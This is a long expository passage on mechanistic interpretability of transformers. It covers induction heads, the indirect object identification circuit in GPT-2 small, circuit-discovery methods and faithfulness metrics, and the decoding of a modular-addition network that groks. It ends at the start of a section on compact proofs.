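These tables let a researcher read a one-layer model's behaviour from its weights. Suppose a head's QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to an earlier "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head then makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. It must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word attends to "keep". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind, which would be hard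 to explain without looking at the weights.

Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. The team counted these heads using the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit. An eigenvector of the OV circuit is a combination of tokens that the circuit only rescales, and a positive eigenvalue means those tokens, taken together, raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copied. The measure is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

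With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to understanding a large database. They fully understood the procedure, but nobody could keep all the entries in mind.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

A model with two layers of 12 heads can be expanded into one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through a head in each layer. A path through two heads moves information twice and behaves like an extra head, which Elhage and colleagues called a *virtual attention head*. Removing all the virtual heads from the model they studied had little effect on its predictions. The second layer used the first layer's output mainly to determine where to attend.

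A later head can use an earlier head's output to compute its values, queries or keys. Using it for the values is called *V-composition* and creates the virtual heads. *Q-composition* and *K-composition* use it for the queries and keys, which changes the later head's attention pattern instead. In the small model, K-composition produced *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

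Take the four tokens "Tove Lund phoned Tove". A reader would guess that "Lund" comes next, even without ever having met the name. A two-layer model can make the same guess with one head in each layer. The scores below are invented:

| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds there | Score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tove | nothing useful | 0 |
| 2 | Lund | "the token before was Tove" | 6 |
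| 3 | phoned | "the token before was Lund" | 0 |
| 4 | Tove | "the token before was phoned" | 0 |

1. The first-layer head is a *previous-token head*. At each position it attends one place back and writes down which token it found there.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its query at position 4 from the current token, "Tove". It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Only the key at position 2 matches.
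3. Softmax turns scores of 0, 6, 0 and 0 into proportions that put about 99% of the attention on position 2.
4. The stream at position 2 also still contains the embedding of "Lund". The induction head's OV circuit copies it, which raises the logit of "Lund" as the next token.

The algebra shows where the match happens. If the previous-token head attends entirely to the token before, the stream at position j after the first layer is W_E t(j) + W_OV(prev) W_E t(j−1), leaving out the other heads. The induction head's score then contains the term

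t(i)ᵀ [W_Eᵀ W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) W_E] t(j−1)

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If its largest entries pair a token with itself, the head attends to whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token. A head in a one-layer model could not do this, because each key depends only on the token at its own position.

The rule works whatever the two tokens are, so Elhage and colleagues tested it by feeding the model random tokens repeated three times. The model had never seen text like this, in which no token normally predicts another. The induction heads still attended to the right places. They also had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching matrix and the OV circuit, as they should if the account is correct.

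The team later found a bug in the software that had measured composition. In the corrected figures, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account is therefore the minimal version of the mechanism in this model. Other models can produce the same behaviour differently. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, there is evidence that an earlier head finds the previous "Tove" and passes on its *position*, which the induction head then shifts forward by one.

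### A sudden change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning* in large models too. A model learns in context when its predictions improve as it reads more of a text, although its weights stay the same. Researchers often measure this by *few-shot* performance, giving the model several worked examples of a task in the prompt and then a new case. Olsson and colleagues used a more general measure, comparing the model's average *loss* on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, in units called nats.

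"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models. Some were small, with one to six layers and either attention alone or attention and MLPs, and others were ordinary language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Because nobody could expand the larger models into readable paths, the paper defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that next token's logit.

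In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The gap between the loss on the 50th token and the lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats. A gap of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, did not show this change.

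The changes in individual predictions also fit. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened on the models. They changed the architecture to let each head mix the key at a position with the key one place earlier, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations on trained small models, removing one head at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

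The team considered the same evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, in-context learning has to be a sum of contributions from heads, so removing a head shows what it contributes. In a model with MLPs, part of the effect may come from heads and MLP layers acting together, which makes the result of removing a head harder to interpret.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models. Its evidence for them consists of the timing of the change during training, based on about 15 snapshots per model, the similarity of their curves to those of small models, and examples of single heads. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching word across English, French and German sentences. Another head handled lines such as "April frog" and "purple frog", each followed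 by a number for its combination of month or colour with animal or fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination.

Such examples show that induction heads can do more than copy literally, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them. Olsson and colleagues pointed out another explanation for the timing. The change may happen when a model first learns to compose heads, and a large model could then form many other useful combinations at once.

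After the change, their measure of in-context learning, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted far better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Since the measure barely distinguishes these two models, it is unlikely to capture the few-shot ability that drew attention to in-context learning in GPT-3.

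### Which heads drive few-shot learning

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran the ablations on larger models and measured few-shot accuracy directly. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Their 12 models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

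To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed the task, and scored each head by how much inserting its average output raised the probability of the correct answer. An increase meant the head had supplied some of the missing information about the task.

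Induction heads and function vector heads were mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function vector score. But the scores were correlated, and a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads would therefore also remove some heads that carried information about the task.

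When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than when they removed heads at random. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two removals had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

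The order reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either group had little more effect than removing random heads. This small-model result fits poorly with the strong ablation effects reported in 2022, but the experiments differ, since Yin and Steinhardt did not remove heads that scored high as both induction and function vector heads.

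The original claim therefore needs narrowing. Induction heads contribute to the general improvement in prediction over a long text and account for nearly all of it in small attention-only models. In larger models, literal induction heads are not the main source of the ability to learn a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also take this change with scale as evidence against strong versions of universality, because the mechanism that matters most in a small model may matter little in a larger one.

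Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may still help models develop function vector heads. In the seven models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had scored high for induction earlier in training, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Nobody had yet tested the idea by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still formed.

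Their result also depends on a score for *literal* repetition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that such a score tends to miss. In a poem, one of these heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because its QK circuit matches an "ee" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows the same sound. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Other heads match a word with its translation or "aunt" with "uncle". Olsson and colleagues had proposed that this looser matching accounted for most in-context learning in large models, and removing only the heads that repeat random tokens does not fully test that proposal.

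### What an attention pattern leaves out

Researchers can easily draw an attention pattern as a map of which words a head connects, and they soon began reading these maps as explanations. Barez and colleagues recall the debate that followed over whether attention could explain a model's behaviour, in which Jain and Wallace (2019) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) took part.

Elhage and colleagues gave a partial answer for attention-only models. If a head acts alone, its pattern and its OV circuit together show exactly how it affects the logits. When heads compose, the pattern can mislead. For example, a previous-token head's important role is to supply keys to an induction head in the next layer, but its own pattern suggests only that it helps predict the next word from the one before. Heads also often attend to an uninformative token, such as a marker at the start of the text, when nothing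 matches. The values there are small, so even strong attention moves almost no information.

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The "a" carried information about Zambia, which an earlier head had written there by attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to attend between places that do not belong together. In 185 test sentences that listed four cities of a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. This behavior could not be seen from the attention pattern on the original text, because "a" has nothing to do with either country.

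### Heads with several jobs

Like a polysemantic neuron, an attention head may do unrelated things in different contexts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Janiak and colleagues, who found one such head in a four-layer transformer. Ablating such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so ablation shows that the head matters but not what it does.

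Most attention heads may have more than one task. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 candidates for heads with a single task, which suggests that about 90% have at least two. The estimate depends on which directions a sparse autoencoder learned and on people's judgement of whether those directions are related. The study also checked the result for one head without an autoencoder. It built a set of texts for each of two tasks and ablated every head in the layer in turn. The same head mattered most for both tasks.

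Luger and colleagues describe a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three jobs. Earlier work had found that it measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also connects the tokens within long words and within years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". The activations for the three jobs form separate clusters. Even so, a label like "years" does not fully predict what the head will do. When the team tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 and then stopped, although the model splits years up to 1999 in the same way.

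A head with varied behaviour may still have a single function. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps answer multiple-choice questions and is also active in dialogues and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it always copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they couldn't state this precisely enough to test it across the data.

Researchers can also go wrong by assuming that a single head does each job. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied transformers trained on artificial data from several independent hidden processes, so that the correct computation was known in advance. The model kept the processes in separate directions of its residual stream, but the heads did not have to divide the work the same way. Some heads specialised in one process, some shared a process, and some handled several processes. The task fixes only the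 sum of the heads' contributions, so a head may look meaningless on its own even when the group carries out exactly the computation that theory predicts.

### The MLP layers

The expansion into paths does not extend through MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The expansion works for attention because, once the attention patterns are fixed, a head's effect on a sum of inputs equals the sum of its effects on each input. A neuron's nonlinear function lacks this property. For example, ReLU applied to 3 + (−2) gives 1, but applied to 3 and −2 separately it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

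A researcher can still expand the total input to a neuron in the first MLP layer, and read from the weights how a neuron in the last MLP layer affects the logits. To connect the first layer to the last, Elhage and colleagues needed to know what the neurons in between represent, and they had little success. They had the most success about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected that superposition made the other neurons hard to interpret.

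Even in ordinary models, some important circuits consist mostly of attention heads. One example is the circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. But many heads take the output of MLP layers as input, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that a researcher who ignores those layers can understand less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters.

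## Finding the circuit behind a task

In *Zoom In*, circuits were features joined by weights that a person could read. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used the word more coarsely, for the part of a model responsible for one behaviour, with whole components such as attention heads as its nodes. They found their circuit mainly by applying a variant of activation patching to a chosen set of prompts. Much of the later work on language models uses "circuit" in this coarser sense. Unlike the curve circuit, which described what certain neurons do with any picture, such a circuit explains a model only on the task that defines it.

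### Two names and a missing word

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the team named the task *indirect object identification*. One can solve it by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. The team made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects, and either the subject or the indirect object could come first.

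They measured performance by the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. However, these figures compare only the two names. Among all possible words, the right name had an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on prompts of this kind.

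To remove a head, the team replaced its output with its average output over sentences that used the same template but contained three different names. Every original prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the signal from heads that detect repetition. The three-name average removes that signal but keeps the grammar of the template. The team also tried setting outputs to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output.

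### Tracing the answer backwards

Activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes after it, so it cannot separate a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to isolate one route from a head to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the queries of a later head.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a three-name prompt, and store the activations from both.
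2. Run the original prompt again. Give the head its output from the three-name prompt, hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it run as usual, and measure the logit difference.

The team started at the logits and worked backward. At each stage, they looked for heads that affected the ones they had just found. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

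| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and send the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
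| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names, once the name movers are gone |

The evidence for the name movers is strong. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The team also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

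The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 when the two names trade places. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. With both signals inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

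On repeated text the induction heads predict the next token, but here later heads unexpectedly use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

They were also surprised that removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the team identified eight of them as backup name movers. Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the removal. The team suggested that the model learned this redundancy because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. The negative heads may be a hedge, since a less confident model has a lower loss when it is wrong. The study gives no direct evidence for either explanation.

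The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single one after the first did little harm, but GPT-2 small could not do the task with all of them removed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. They run the circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output.

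*Faithfulness* measures how close F(C) is to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But if a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one, a researcher who finds just one will get a perfect score and miss half the mechanism.

*Completeness* addresses this by removing the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model. The difference

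|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every possible K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. When the team searched for the worst sets, however, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

*Minimality* asks whether each head is needed. For every head v there should be some set K such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

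|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness was the easiest test to pass. The team built a naive circuit from 13 of the heads, without the backup and negative ones. Its gap from the model was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Removing heads at random showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly in the search for worst cases. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains everything the model uses, or that no other circuit would score as well. Barez and colleagues also ask for a test of necessity, in which removing the circuit should damage the behaviour more than removing a random set of components of the same size.

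The circuit helped the team predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong answer, "John", above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. The team conceded that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

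### Automating the search

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey led by Lee Sharkey, describes the general procedure in five steps:

1. Choose a task and a dataset on which the model performs it.
2. Divide the model into nodes and edges. The nodes are usually heads and MLP layers, though some recent studies use learned features.
3. Use interventions to find the nodes and edges that matter for the task.
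4. Propose what each part does, test the proposal and revise it.
5. Score the finished circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

The fourth step depends most on intuition, and papers rarely report failed attempts. Automation has mostly addressed the third step. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated it with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm compares predictions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different.

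1. Start with the whole graph and order its nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, in which the task is absent.
3. If the divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Continue until no nodes remain.

A larger threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC did less well in other tests. Its results varied with the threshold, the performance measure and the corrupted prompts, and it found the negative name movers only when τ was very small.

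ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once, using the same backward calculation that adjusts weights in training. Write L for the measure of performance, and e_clean and e_corr for an edge's activation on the original and corrupted prompts. Then

L(after patching) ≈ L(before) + (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e_clean

The last factor, the gradient, is the rate at which L changes as the activation begins to move. If an activation goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated change in L is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. The estimate is wrong if L, plotted against the activation, curves between 2 and 5.

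Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, then kept the edges with the largest estimated effects. On two of three tasks, the method matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did, even though its estimates agreed poorly with real patching. In the one task they checked, the squared correlation was 0.27, and the method tended to overestimate effects about twofold. The ranking of edges can evidently be useful even when the individual estimates are inaccurate. The method also fails with KL divergence, because KL divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered model and every gradient is therefore zero. Syed and colleagues recommended discarding most edges with attribution patching, then running ACDC on the rest.

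Like Conmy and colleagues, they warned against relying too much on the circuits people had found as an answer key, because people may have included edges that do nothing and missed some that matter.

Each of these methods starts again for every task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find circuits in general. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that a gradient method ranks highest. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the edges leaving one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

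Φ = w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, f₀ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f the circuit's faithfulness, f₀ a target, and w and λ are fixed weights. The agent gains by cutting edges until faithfulness falls below the target, when the second term imposes a heavy penalty.

Khadka trained the agent on four versions each of three tasks and tested it on seven others, all in GPT-2 small. Without further training, it found most or all of the components named in earlier studies, where such studies existed. But other methods need less computation or find smaller circuits. For indirect object identification, ACDC reached the required faithfulness with 211 edges after 11,918 runs of the model. The agent kept 1,123 edges after 2,528 runs, and the gradient method needed 1,000 edges with no search runs. Training the agent took about 600,000 runs. The experiment shows that a search procedure can carry over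 between tasks, but not yet that this saves computation. Khadka left out the induction task because finding a faithful circuit for it required starting from about 16,000 edges, too many for the agent to handle.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the 87% figure for the indirect object circuit. An ablation involves at least six choices, including whether to cut nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and whether to treat word positions separately. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

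Wang and colleagues described their circuit partly in terms of edges but scored it by removing nodes. When Miller and colleagues removed edges instead, still taking word positions into account, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single three-name prompt instead of an average over many. It also fell when they ablated at every position, and some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

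A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after the circuit is compared with the full model. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues compared averages, and Miller and colleagues found that scoring each prompt first gave substantially higher scores.

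The example also shows that a circuit can match a model on average without matching it on any single prompt. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The extreme values may partly come from dividing by a logit difference near zero, but that would not explain such a wide spread among ordinary prompts. The circuit is a much weaker explanation of how GPT-2 small handles a particular sentence than one would expect from the 87% figure.

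Better measurement would not remove all of this disagreement. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from code, so its algorithm was known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. If a researcher swaps in activations from another prompt, nothing changes and the edge looks unnecessary. If they set the edge to zero, the model loses the positions and fails. Which ablation is appropriate depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. A faithfulness score can still be informative, but only if the reader knows which ablation produced it.

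### Who chooses the task

Researchers decide which prompts belong to a task, and a model may not group them in the same way. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a circuit for either task scored close to zero or below on the other. Yet a single circuit found from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits. Nearly all its edges were also in at least one of those circuits. The search had merged two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the scores on the two tasks.

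The same thing may happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks with different wording, length or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. For indirect object identification, they did so for 3 of 21. In one model, a circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. In most of the other pairs, circuits transferred in only one direction, so the two mechanisms may overlap or one may include the other. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each before searching for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

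People also choose tasks that are easy to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* explains that it reused indirect object identification because the answer is one token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. *CircuitKIT* (2026) adds that circuit searches need matched pairs of prompts, which are hard to construct for ordinary datasets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the result "streetlight interpretability" and notes that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Success on a few convenient tasks is therefore poor evidence of how hard the next task will be.

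### Which search methods work best

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to make the comparisons fairer in *MIB*. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses four models, fixed pairs of prompts and hidden test data. Two of its tasks, indirect object identification and arithmetic, were already familiar. The team added multiple-choice questions and school science questions because hardly anyone had studied them this way.

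The benchmark defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. It then scores a method over circuits of many sizes, where k is the proportion of edges kept:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards finding parts that help with the task. CMD, the circuit–model distance, rewards behaving like the full model, mistakes included, and its best value is 0. These are some of the CMD results:

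| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Same, with gradients at several points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The fourth method reduces the error from curvature by taking gradients at several points between the corrupted and original inputs, and it did best on average. Keeping whole nodes did badly because each node brings many edges with it. Exact patching was surprisingly unreliable, possibly because it takes so much computation that the team used fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

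Searches that used activations from a matched prompt beat those that used average activations, but this was expected because the benchmark also scores circuits with matched prompts. Scoring with a different ablation might favor a different method. *CircuitKIT* notes that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team combined the scores of several search methods and got the strongest CPR results, including 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the names task. A value above 1 means that the circuits outperformed the full model on average, so the score shows that this method finds helpful parts but doesn't show that the circuits copy the model accurately. Another team repeatedly resampled the training prompts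 and discarded edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Its CMD was 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the names task, but 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09.

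## Small networks decoded in full, and whether networks learn the same things

A language model does so many things that researchers can study only a small part of its behaviour at a time, and the part they choose affects what they find. A small network trained on one mathematical task avoids this problem because researchers can run it on every possible input. They also know in advance what structure a good solution could exploit. The field's most complete explanations are of such networks. Small networks also allow a stricter test of universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, because a team can train the same network a hundred times and decode the result each time.

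### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on *modular addition*. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then sits at angle wa on a circle, and its embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers add the angles of a and b by approximating two identities from school trigonometry:

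cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last matrices give each candidate answer c a logit made of terms of the form

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. Adding 8 and 6 means adding the angles 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the angle 60°, or two o'clock. Each answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and two o'clock, so the answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and the answer 8 scores −1.

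With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network avoids such near ties by using five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On most of these circles, consecutive numbers are far apart. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, showed that the embedding used only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a simple formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%.

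Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously hurt performance, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts outside the explanation were slightly harmful noise. No circuit in a language model has passed a comparable test. However, the formulas are approximations, and fitting one to a neuron does not explain how ReLU produces a product of two cosines.

### Gradual learning behind a sudden jump

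The network got every training pair right early but failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. Its test accuracy then climbed quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had described this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it *grokking*. Test accuracy alone suggests that the network finds the solution suddenly.

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues define two *progress measures* that track what happened before the jump. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, and it falls as the general solution improves. *Excluded loss* is the training loss with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

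1. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorized. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, and restricted loss stayed high.
2. From 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit formed. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed its memorized answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

The general solution was therefore mostly in place before the jump. The team attributes the last phase to *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not grok. Researchers can compute these measures only once they know which frequencies the finished network uses, and the measures do not predict when a jump will come.

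### What a full explanation can prove

A good enough explanation of a network should support a guarantee about its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP. Each network takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

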